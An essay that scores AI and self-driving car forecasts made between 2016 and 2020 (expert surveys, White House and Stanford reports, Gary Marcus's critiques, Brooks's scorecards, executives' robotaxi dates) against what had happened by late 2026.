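Ten years after the survey, the 50% date has arrived for 28 of the 32 tasks. Taking the 10% and 90% dates into account as well, the answers imply that AI should have done about 18 of those 28. (This is for the wording that Levermore used. When Grace and colleagues averaged both forms of the question, only 20 tasks had a 50% date within ten years.)

The count of achieved tasks is 13, including ten from Levermore. Alexander adds the high-school history essay, which ChatGPT could write by 2023, and Zhang and colleagues add the Atari video games, which a DeepMind program mastered in 2020. The last is translation, since language models now translate most kinds of text as well as a fluent amateur.

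Another seven depend on how strict the grader is:

- handling telephone banking without annoying customers more than a human operator does
- recognising an object after seeing one picture of it
- reading aloud so well that an expert can't tell the result from a voice actor
- learning to translate a language from subtitled films
- working out the physical laws of a virtual world
- composing a song good enough for the American top 40
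- imitating a particular singer's new song perfectly

The remaining eight tasks are all games or physical jobs for robots. In 2023, Levermore found that none had been achieved. Some of the games may now be feasible but not yet demonstrated, because laboratories turned to language models and had less reason to try them. Laundry is a clearer failure. The survey's standard was a robot that folds clothes as well and as fast as a shop employee. Figure's home robots, whose test jobs included folding towels, still fail too often to meet it.

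Excluding those eight, the count is between 13 and 20, so the experts' total of about 18 still looks reasonable. But their mistakes on individual tasks were often large, as these examples show. The dates of success up to 2023 come from Alexander.

| Task | 50% date given in 2016 | When AI did it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | Right |
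| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | Right |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2021 | Too slow |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy room | 2026 | 2022 | Too slow |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | Not by 2023 | Too fast |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | Late 2021 | Not yet | Too fast |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam contest | 2051 | By 2026 | Too slow |
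| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | By 2026 | Too slow |

The experts were most overconfident about games and robots. They gave AI at least a 90% chance of doing each of nine tasks by 2026. It has clearly done four: playing poker, sorting long lists of numbers, grouping unfamiliar objects and answering simple factual questions. Telephone banking is arguable. The four misses were laundry and three video-game tasks, including Angry Birds.

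The researchers greatly underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. They gave it a 50% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, within 35 years. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reported that models had passed the human baseline in competition mathematics, and this autumn's proofs settled problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. The miss was worse than the 50% date suggests, because the researchers put the chance at only 10% by 2031.

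AI researchers surveyed in 2016 estimated a 50% chance that AI would produce publishable mathematics research within 50 years, and a 10% chance by 2026. The task required AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove publishable theorems and to come up with the theorems itself. AI has done the proving, about 40 years before the 50% date. A strict grader might not count the second part as met, since the famous results of 2026 answered questions that people had asked.

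For policy, the pattern of these errors matters more than the total. The survey would have given a government a fairly good idea of how much would change, which would have helped it set the size of a retraining budget. But it would have misled the government about whom to retrain, by putting shop staff who fold clothes well ahead of people who do mathematics.

### The surveys of 2018 and 2019

Researchers ran two more surveys before GPT-3 was released. In summer 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences and received 164 complete responses. In autumn 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the same two conferences Grace and colleagues used, and analysed forecasts from 296 of them. The table compares the long-range results of both surveys with the earlier ones.

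| Survey | What machines must be able to do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | 2138 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 90% of paid tasks, as well as a typical person | 2043 |
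| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 99% of paid tasks, as well as a typical person | 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |

The 2018 and 2019 surveys both asked about automating roughly 90% of work, and their results were 17 years apart. The 2018 survey included participants at a conference on human-level AI, who were more optimistic than the other respondents. It also asked only for the year in which the chance would reach a given level, and questions in that form produce earlier dates. The gap is therefore not good evidence that experts changed their minds.

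The 2018 survey was unusual in asking for shares of work at fixed times. The median respondent thought AI could already automate 21.5% of the tasks that people are paid to do, and expected 40% by 2023 and 60% by 2028. There is no agreed list of human tasks, so even the figure for 2018 was impossible to check. McKinsey's estimate from the year before was more than twice as high. Todd's figure for the share of work tasks that AI assists with can't be used to check these estimates either, because it measures adoption and the respondents were estimating capability.

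The 2019 survey is more informative about how experts change their minds, because it repeated 18 of the narrow tasks from 2016. For 13 of them, the new 50% date was earlier. The researchers brought the bestselling novel forward from 2059 to 2034 and the Putnam contest forward by 29 years, even though Zhang and colleagues had made the test harder by requiring a public achievement instead of mere feasibility. The change on mathematics, at least, was in the right direction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the large improvement in language models since 2016 explains the new date for the novel.

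The experts' long-range forecast hardly changed between 2016 and 2019. The year by which they gave human-level AI a 50% chance moved from 2058 to 2060 when calculated the same way for both surveys, although the 2019 definition was easier to satisfy. Zhang and colleagues also asked 49 of the 2016 respondents the original question again. As a group, their 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that could be due to chance in so small a sample.

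It is strange to expect AI to write novels and win mathematics contests decades sooner, but human-level AI no sooner. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant correlation within the 2019 sample between people's forecasts for the narrow tasks and for human-level AI. The researchers' good overall result on the 32 tasks is therefore weak evidence for their date of 2060, since they don't appear to have based one forecast on the other.

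## Claims about what machines could not do

Surveys and panels at least tried to say when AI would reach a given level. Many other policy texts gave no date and relied on a view of what AI was: a collection of tools, each good for one job, which would not add up to general intelligence however good the individual tools became. The argument usually went like this:

1. Engineers build each AI system for one kind of task.
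2. Decades of work on widening such systems have achieved very little.
3. General AI will therefore need separate breakthroughs, and nobody knows what they are.
4. A government can therefore treat AI as a set of single-purpose tools and regulate each one where people use it.

In its 2016 report, the National Science and Technology Council described narrow AI as a set of separate problems. It wrote in a footnote that the apparent need for special methods for each problem had made it "infeasible" to turn any single solution into generally intelligent behaviour. It added that decades of attempts had "made little headway", and that leading researchers saw "no clear path toward General AI". In its advice on regulation, the Council assumed that AI would arrive inside particular products. When a company put AI into a car or a drone, it advised, officials should first ask whether existing rules already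 dealt with the risk.

The panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, whose members included Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, agreed that each application took years of its own research. It also expected some older forms of AI to return over the next fifteen years as researchers came to see the "inevitable limitations of purely end-to-end deep learning approaches". In end-to-end deep learning, one neural network learns a whole job from examples, with no hand-written parts.

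### Where the argument went wrong

In 2016, each AI system performed a single task, and most attempts to make them more general had failed. The Council also warned against inferring broad ability from success at one task, which was sensible advice in a year when AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players.

Commentators were wrong to conclude that general ability would need its own breakthrough, because a single task, predicting the next word, turned out to teach a system many abilities at once. The task is as narrow in form as playing Go, but the text contains sums, recipes, court judgments and computer programs. A network that keeps improving at prediction has to learn something about all of them, so nobody needed to broaden it afterwards.

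Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, in 2017, after both reports had come out. A defender of the argument could say that it was the separate breakthrough. But the researchers designed it for machine translation, which the Council had listed as an example of narrow AI, so a solution to one narrow problem did generalise. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 then needed much more computing and data but no new idea of similar importance.

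Elsewhere in its report, the Stanford panel placed pocket calculators and human brains on one spectrum, and wrote that they differed in "scale, speed, degree of autonomy, and generality" and not in kind. This better premise gave the panel reason to at least consider whether a larger version of an existing system might be more general. The panel didn't follow this up, and its summary still described AI as a set of separate applications.

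The panel's conclusion about policy held up a little better than the reasoning behind it. Delivery drones still need aviation rules, however language models develop. But the panel counted at least sixteen American agencies that governed sectors related to AI, and a single language model can now do work that falls under most of them. The European Union faced the same problem when it had to add rules for general-purpose models to an AI Act drafted around particular uses.

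### The White House list of milestones

The Council recommended that a subcommittee watch for its three kinds of milestone and report regularly to senior officials, which gave its readers a way to find out whether it was wrong.

One kind was a single method for fields that used to need several. This was already happening in 2016, when the Stanford panel reported that learning from data had pushed aside theorem proving, planning, physics-based vision and much of the older work on probability. The panel presented this as a research trend and advised young researchers not to forget the older methods, but the change was very close to what the Council's researchers had told it to watch for. A similar change came to language in October 2018, when Google released BERT, a network that others could adapt with a little extra training. It beat existing systems on eleven language tasks. By 2023 the leading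 models also accepted images.

Another was transfer learning, in which training on one task makes others much quicker to learn. GPT-3 did this in mid-2020. Earlier language systems usually needed *fine-tuning*, a round of further training for each task, but Freedom to Tinker's *GPT-3 Raises Complex Questions for Philosophy and Policy* (2020) pointed out that GPT-3 did not. This exceeded the Council's requirement, which was only that new tasks become quicker to learn. The Council's own example, a translation model that quickly learns to write Russian poetry, took longer to achieve because over 90% of GPT-3's training text was in English. Models of the GPT-4 generation, from 2023, could translate Chinese into French and write Russian verse on request, though the Council had set no standard for the quality of the verse.

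The remaining milestone was success at broader and less structured tasks. Agents that work from a vague request fit that description well, but the Council's example was the housecleaning robot, and a grader who goes by the example has to say that the milestone has not been met.

An official who took the list seriously in August 2020 would have had good reason to tell the White House that something had changed. Much of the commentary was less enthusiastic. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* also called the model "completely mindless" in its headline. One specialist told Digital Trends that growing the models reduced "our dependence on task-specific data", which is roughly the transfer milestone, but would not call GPT-3 a major step forward because it needed so much computing that it was "extremely impractical". Heavy computing requirements affect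 deployment, but they are a poor guide to what the next few models will be able to do.

### Marcus and the wall

The period's most persistent sceptic was Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had also founded a machine learning company. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018), published in January, set out the technical case for scepticism. That May, he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at the same university, presented the sceptical view to a much wider audience in a *New York Times* op-ed.

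Marcus's January 2018 paper names ten problems with deep learning. Among other things, deep learning needed far more data than people do, coped badly with situations even slightly different from its training, could not tell causes from correlations, and was hard to build dependable products with. Marcus introduced most of the ten problems with the words "thus far", and the list is hard to fault as a description of deep learning at the time. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) reviews the problems and finds them reminiscent of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticisms of an earlier generation of AI.

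Marcus also forecast in the paper that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", much as he had anticipated in 2012. Nearly nine years later, deep learning is still the method behind the progress, so the forecast was "too slow". Its vague wording makes the size of the error hard to measure. If "may well" means 60% and "approaching" means within a few years, the Brier score is 0.36, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

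Marcus's reason for expecting a wall matters more, because he relied on it for years. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Gary Marcus Probes AI's Limitations*, he objected to machine learning's bias toward treating everything as learned and nothing as innate, and thought that algorithms would have to copy human learning much more accurately before machines could form goals and solve problems. The Next Web (2020) reported in February that he wanted "an intelligence framed around enduring, abstract knowledge", and concluded that without it even robust AI was a long way off. OpenAI described GPT-3 three months later. It had learned from text, quite unlike a child, and nobody had built in the kind of knowledge Marcus thought necessary.

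AI systems in 2026 rarely rely on a neural network alone, since agents also use calculators, search engines and ordinary programs. People trusted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because Lean, which follows explicit rules of logic, had checked it. The Stanford panel listed theorem proving among the older methods that had been neglected, and predicted that some of them would return. That prediction has partly come true, with four years left to run. However, the older methods have returned mostly as tools for language models. They have not replaced deep learning as the source of new abilities, though a reader worried about "inevitable limitations" would have expected them to.

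The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018) responded to the op-ed within days in *People are unique, but brains are not magic*. She agreed with Marcus that people have a unique set of cognitive traits that engineers are very unlikely to reproduce, but she worried that the op-ed could lead to a backlash in which people would decide that AI was impossible, or not very smart. This is a risk for policy because an official who reads an accurate list of what machines get wrong today can easily conclude that there is nothing to prepare for.

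### Frogs on a log

Marcus and Davis made much more specific claims when GPT-3 appeared. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), they asked whether the model was an important step toward general AI, and said in the subtitle that it "has no idea what it's talking about". They published the full evidence as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020).

Each test was the beginning of a short passage, which GPT-3 had to continue. OpenAI had refused to give Marcus and Davis access, so the researcher Douglas Summers-Stay ran the tests for them, most at two settings. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 runs. They warned that these totals were "essentially meaningless" because they had written the passages to be difficult, tried them first on a game that used a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it continued sensibly. The totals therefore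 do not show that GPT-3 fails half of common-sense questions.

In June 2022, Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, tried 80 of the passages on a newer version of the model. Some of the changes were odd:

| What the passage describes | GPT-3 in August 2020 | GPT-3 in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| You drink cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice in it | You die | It won't taste great, but it will probably be fine |
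| The dinner table is wider than the doorway | You cut the door in half with a table saw | You turn the table sideways |
| At your birth, your mother was in Barcelona and your father in Tokyo | You were born in Barcelona at one setting, in Tokyo at the other | You were born in an aeroplane |
| Six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join | Seven frogs | Five frogs |

Alexander retried six of the 2020 failures and found four now correct, one questionable and one still wrong. Davis and Marcus correctly objected that retesting only old failures can detect improvement but never deterioration. Counting open forecasts only when events settle them early creates the same kind of bias. Davis and Marcus found the new answers much less bizarre, but under strict marking the success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%.

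Their rerun was a fair measurement of one model in June 2022, but it was misleading as evidence about the future, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than six months later and the leading models of 2026 routinely get questions like these four right. SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning with many trick questions, offers a rough check of this on unfamiliar questions. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The makers of the test have now crossed out their statement that people beat every model, and with only nine people in the comparison, a difference of two points means very little.

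Another weakness of retesting famous failures is that developers can read about them too. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes a question about a supposed effect of Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-3 had answered it with nonsense about the prices of corn and krill, but later gave the same sensible answer every time. The model may have improved generally, or somebody may have corrected that particular answer. Testers can avoid this ambiguity by writing new questions.

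Showing that a language model cannot do something is also hard. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, retries some of Marcus's earlier questions. Its author first told GPT-3 that it was talking to Stephen Hawking, described as someone who answers correctly even when the questions are silly, and GPT-3 then answered all of them well. A failure shows only what a model did with one wording on one occasion, and a different prompt may bring out the ability.

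Some of the sceptics' claims were about understanding rather than performance. Marcus and Davis wrote that GPT-3 had "no sense whatsoever about how those words relate to the world". Downes replied that every mistake they cited was a mistake in language that happened to correspond to a factual error, and suggested ten times more data as the remedy. More data and computing did remove most of the mistakes. That doesn't refute the claim about understanding, since someone can always say that a system which answers perfectly still understands nothing. The Stanford panel described the same reaction to IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 and which critics promptly decided used brute force and was not really intelligent. The claim may matter in philosophy, but it can't be scored as a prediction and is of little use to a labour ministry.

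### Right once, right every time

Marcus's complaint that the output of AI systems could not be trusted has lasted better than the other sceptical claims. *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions* is an interview from his time running a machine learning company that Uber bought at the end of 2016. In it he said that researchers were "nowhere near" a system that could summarise an article in a way you would trust, and that nobody would put a legal document into Google Translate and assume the answer was correct. Language models have summarised articles well for several years, so he was too pessimistic about the ability itself. His emphasis on trust has held up better, because careful lawyers still check the output.

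*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google, is the best recent measurement of this problem. It presents 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers put each question to 18 models several times.

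The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and they solved every question family when given four tries. But their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right on every repeat and every variant. The best of the five scored 92.4%, and *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The least consistent of the 18 models had a gap of 80 percentage points between what it could do at least once and what it could do every time.

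These figures understate how well the models answer easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if the failure would seem absurd to people. The exam still shows that the leading models can answer all these questions but do not do so reliably. The sceptics of 2020 tended to treat ability and reliability as the same thing.

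For a policy about jobs or safety, reliability can matter as much as ability. Suppose a clerical process has twenty steps, and a model gets each step right 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the model completes the whole process without a mistake about 54% of the time (0.97^20). An office using the model would need some way to catch the errors, and might well keep a person to do it. The sceptics who said that deep learning was hard to engineer with were describing this kind of problem, and they were right to expect it to slow adoption.

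Vision is the weakest area. It accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam, and letting a model reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text. Marcus also won an argument about vision with Andrew Ng, a leading champion of deep learning. In 2016 Ng proposed as a rule of thumb that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a talk at his old college, Hampshire College, Marcus answered with a photograph of a no-parking sign covered in stickers, which Google's captioning program had described as a refrigerator full of food and drinks.

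Ng's rule was badly wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive. It suggested that machines would master tasks people do at a glance first and long chains of reasoning much later. In 2026 AI can prove famous theorems, and although models describe ordinary photographs far better than they used to, they still sometimes make mistakes as simple as miscounting mugs.

### Why the home robots are late

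The Stanford panel made one sceptical forecast that has held up almost entirely. It expected technical constraints and the high cost of reliable machinery to limit commercial home robots to narrowly defined uses "for the foreseeable future", and ten years later most home robots are still vacuum cleaners.

The panel gave a good reason for this. It considered navigation largely solved, at least in places where nothing moves. Handling objects was harder, and deep learning had barely begun to help because large sets of labelled examples are much harder to collect for robots than for programs that process text or images. Millions of people had already put text and photographs on the internet, but there was no similarly large collection of recordings of robots doing tasks such as folding towels.

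Figure's home trials support that explanation, since its robots did far better with the dataset of human behaviour than without it. Lack of data is unlikely to be the whole problem, because motors and hands still break and humanoids are expensive to make. But the panel named a specific shortage that other people could measure, whereas the Council had relied on the failure of past attempts. A specific cause also gives officials some warning of when the forecast might stop holding. If robot companies gather data on a scale close to that of the text that trained GPT-3, the panel's sceptical forecast will deserve much less weight than it has deserved so far.

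## Claims that repeated technologists' deadlines: driverless cars and radiology

The Stanford panel looked closely at what was holding back home robots, and its forecast for them has held up. It was much bolder about driverless cars, and its transport chapter mentioned wide adoption within four years, a date taken from someone else. Officials often borrowed dates too, since hardly anyone in a transport ministry could judge how close a prototype was to working and many executives were willing to give an estimate.

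### Ten million self-driving cars

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence report states twice, "Autonomous transportation will soon be commonplace." It later adds, "A recent report predicts self-driving cars to be widely adopted by 2020." The footnote cites a Business Insider article with a headline about 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020.

The forecast was more modest than the headline. According to The Drive's *Study Claims 10 Million Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road*, Business Insider counted any car that could accelerate, brake and steer "with limited or no driver interaction". That definition covered features Tesla and Mercedes-Benz already sold. Business Insider expected fully autonomous cars to appear in 2019, still with a person behind the wheel, and driverless ones to become common only well after 2020. Futurism also noted that the forecast covered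 only cars with a human operator.

By that definition, the forecast came true. Canalys' *Level 2 autonomous driving Q4 2020 and full year 2020* (2021) counted 11.2 million cars sold in 2020 alone with Level 2 features, meaning the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. Sales had grown 78% in a year, which implies that about 6.3 million more were sold in 2019, so Business Insider's forecast was too low.

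The panel left out the definition, and most of its transport chapter is about the kind of car that the definition mostly excluded. It expected commuters to work or entertain themselves on the way, old and disabled people to travel more freely, and city-dwellers to own fewer cars and live further from their jobs. A car that needs a watchful driver would bring about few of these changes. The panel knew the difference, since on the same page it doubted that Tesla's semi-autonomous approach could last, because people would pay less attention as they came to trust the car. But it didn't tell readers which kind of car the 2020 forecast was about.

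Others repeated the number in the same way. The World Economic Forum (2017) quoted it in February 2017, adding that a lot of development still had to happen. In March 2018, Stanford Magazine put it in a headline, *In Two Years, There Could Be 10 Million Self-Driving Cars* (2018). The article opened with Stephen Zoepf, who ran Stanford's automotive research centre and had bet against a much less ambitious prediction. A friend thought that by 27 May 2024 a commercially available car would be able to take Zoepf from a hotel on the Las Vegas Strip to downtown with no human intervention. Zoepf probably won the bet, because Amazon's driverless taxi company, Zoox, still covered only small parts of Las Vegas at the start of 2026.

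Business Insider's forecast of 10 million vehicles was about driver assistance, and it was correct. By 2020, a Deseret News columnist had taken it to mean cars that needed no driver and was asking what had happened to them. The forecast had become well known as a failed prediction about driverless cars.

### Dates from the people building the cars

Unlike Business Insider, executives usually gave dates without defining what they were predicting. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reviews about twenty industry predictions that he had copied from a web page in March 2017. Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and he had sat on the Stanford panel. Eighteen of the predictions were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true, either on time or late.

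Chris Urmson, who had led Google's driverless car project, once hoped that his son would never need a driving licence because driverless cars would be plentiful by 2020. According to Brooks, Urmson later spoke of a slow introduction. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in April 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks doubted this, as did Kai-Fu Lee, who had warned in 2017 that software would take over many jobs. No Tesla robotaxis appeared in 2020.

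Executives may believe the dates they give, since they see the prototype improve every month and outsiders don't. But an early date also attracts investors and engineers, and there is little penalty for missing it. Brooks points out that Musk's predictions helped Tesla's share price. An official who repeats the date as a neutral estimate leaves out these incentives, which are a reason to discount it. The Stanford panel had this problem within its own membership, since one member, Astro Teller, came from X, the laboratory then developing Google's cars.

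Anthony Foxx, the US transportation secretary, went further than the panel. According to *Where's My Self-Driving Car?* (2021), he declared in 2016 that fully autonomous cars would be everywhere by 2021. If he put it that way, he expected adoption much too soon.

The British case is less clear. BBC's *Hammond* reported a November 2017 interview with Philip Hammond, the chancellor, under the headline "Driverless cars will be on UK roads by 2021". But Hammond had called it an objective to have "fully driverless cars" in use by then, with no safety attendant on board, and he admitted that he had never been in one. The Budget paper a few days later was softer still. As quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Budget 2017* (2017), the government "wants to see" such cars on the roads by 2021 and would set out how companies could test them without a safety operator. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, took this to be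 mainly about testing, as did Charlene Rohr of RAND Europe in RAND's *Driverless Cars* (2017).

Within a week, the same policy had been presented as a prediction, an objective, a wish and a change to the testing rules. "Missed goal" is the fairest description. The British public could not hail a driverless taxi in 2021, and in 2025 the government was still preparing for the first commercial pilots, which it hoped to allow from spring 2026. Hammond's spending didn't depend heavily on the date. When the BBC asked about drivers' jobs, he said the country could not "hide from change" and had to equip people for new careers, but the retraining scheme in the Budget was to start with digital and construction skills.

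The BBC also quoted the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson, who had recently been in a self-driving car that made two potentially fatal mistakes in 50 miles. He thought the technology was "a very long way off". Fifty miles is a tiny sample, but the chancellor had no first-hand experience at all.

Rohr made the usual forecast about jobs, that machines would replace less skilled workers such as taxi and lorry drivers, and urged governments to retrain those likely to lose their work. She gave no number or date, so the forecast can't be scored. Progress on driverless lorries has been slow. Aurora, the company Urmson went on to run, began using them to haul freight between Dallas and Houston in 2025, but soon put an observer back in the cab. Rohr's other main premise, that driverless cars would crash less because they don't speed, tire or get distracted, has held up well.

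### How many miles would prove it

People without inside knowledge could see that the dates were too early. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers.

Suppose that a car has a probability F of causing a death in any one mile. The probability of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n, which is very close to e^(−Fn) when F is tiny. To be confident at level C that the true rate is below F, the tester needs a run so long that a car with rate F would get through it cleanly only 1 − C of the time. Solving for n gives:

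n = −ln(1 − C)/F

American drivers' rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Just to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse than people, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (−ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by the human rate). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

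The Stanford panel reported that Google's cars had driven 1.5 million miles, about half of one per cent of the distance needed to prove that they were as safe as human drivers. Human drivers would cover 1.5 million miles without a death more than 98% of the time, so the cars' record provided almost no evidence about their risk of fatal crashes. A developer could still have decided to launch without the proof, or regulators could have accepted weaker evidence, but anyone who expected wide adoption by 2020 needed to explain which of these would happen.

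Waymo's driverless mileage reached 271 million in the middle of 2026, which is not quite enough to pass the test. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The Waymo was clearly not to blame, but the human fatality rate also includes crashes involving blameless drivers. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates gives a useful result much sooner.

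### Brooks's own dates

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published his own predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. As Brooks (2021) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, he predicted that most of the events would happen "no earlier than" a given year, some "by" a given year, and a few not in his lifetime, which he counted as ending in 2050. He leaves the original predictions unchanged and adds dated comments beside them.

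This is a much better practice than almost anyone else's in the period, but the form of the predictions makes them easier to get right. If Brooks says something will happen no earlier than 2024, he scores a success in 2024 whether it happens the next day or never. Someone who had said "never" to everything would look just as good so far. Brooks recognises this, and has said he may recolour such entries as too optimistic if the event still hasn't happened years later. One such entry is the dedicated freeway lane for driverless cars, which he predicted for no earlier than 2021, when nobody seemed to be working on one.

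He may have been wrong to predict that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let people choose any pick-up and drop-off point. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He doesn't concede the point, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck, and because in his experience as a regular customer Waymo is more restrictive than a human driver about where it stops.

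Treasury secretary Mnuchin's remark that self-driving cars were not AI raised the same problem of a definition that could move as the technology improved. Brooks has a better defence, because he wrote in January 2019, long before Waymo's service in San Francisco, that "driverless" meant nobody in the car "or even operating it remotely". Still, Waymo's remote staff don't drive the cars. They look at the camera images and answer a question or suggest a route. For a passenger or a taxi driver, the predicted event has happened, and the verdict on deployment should be "too slow". In financial terms it is less clear, since a taxi that needs expensive human help saves less money.

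Brooks says that companies don't publish how often their driverless cars need human help, and reports a common belief that it is every few miles. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars can treat these as stop signs, but sometimes request confirmation from a person. So many did so at once that the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

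Brooks did well on the speed of adoption. He predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. That prediction is still open, though he has been a little too pessimistic about progress so far. In January 2026, when Waymo was in five cities, he thought it had a good chance of reaching ten by the end of the year. By November it was in 15 metropolitan areas. Waymo would have to more than triple that number by the end of 2027 to prove him wrong.

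Brooks has explained why his dates were later than the industry's. Research, hype, deployment and change in the wider economy each move at their own speed, and people assume that fast progress in one means fast progress in the others. This is good advice for cars, because each new city needs vehicles, depots and permits. It was less helpful for software. In the same 2021 scorecard, Brooks classed GPT-3 as one of the year's "overhyped stupidities", but its successors spread around the world without needing new facilities in each city.

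### The cars in autumn 2026

Waymo estimates that over 271 million miles its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers.

Waymo made that comparison itself, but an independent one found a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it reports 68% fewer of these per mile for Waymo than for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Crashes with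 injuries were 81% less frequent, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

The study covers about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that it found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, perhaps because the kinds of crashes people report differ by city. Lewinsky notes in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* that the good results did not extend to Austin.

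All of this driving took place before November 2025, when Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways. Waymo paused those rides in May 2026, and then recalled nearly 3,900 cars to fix their software after at least 13 had driven into highway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). It later resumed the service. On 5 November three Waymos entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

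California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that nobody was hurt on Route 101, and that Waymo must show its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return. At the end of the month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in two recalls, for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

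In 2016, the Stanford panel expected software to become better than people at seeing the road, with better planning to follow, and thought that driverless cars might arrive suddenly once the hardware was safe and robust. These failures suggest that seeing well is not enough, because software can easily detect an officer's raised hand without understanding what it means. Brooks wrote in 2021 that unusual situations, and even some fairly common ones, had delayed the industry before it reached the problems that worried him most. Performance on city streets in good weather was a poor guide to how long the remaining problems would take to solve.

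Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Its fleet has more than doubled since August 2025, when Brooks found an estimate of about 1,800 cars. But Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, which means they drive the equivalent of Waymo's total driverless mileage in about 45 minutes.

| Claim | Verdict | What happened |
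|---|---|---|
| Business Insider: 10 million cars with at least partial self-driving by 2020 | Right | 11.2 million sold in 2020 alone |
| Stanford panel's version: self-driving cars widely adopted by 2020 | Too fast | No wide adoption even in 2026 |
| Foxx: fully autonomous cars everywhere by 2021 | Too fast | Waymo is in 15 metropolitan areas |
| Musk: a million robotaxis in 2020 | Too fast | None in 2020 |
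| British Budget: driverless cars on the roads by 2021 | Missed goal | Commercial pilots planned for 2026 |
| Brooks: no door-to-door driverless taxis in a major US city before 2032 | Too slow, unless remote help disqualifies them | San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
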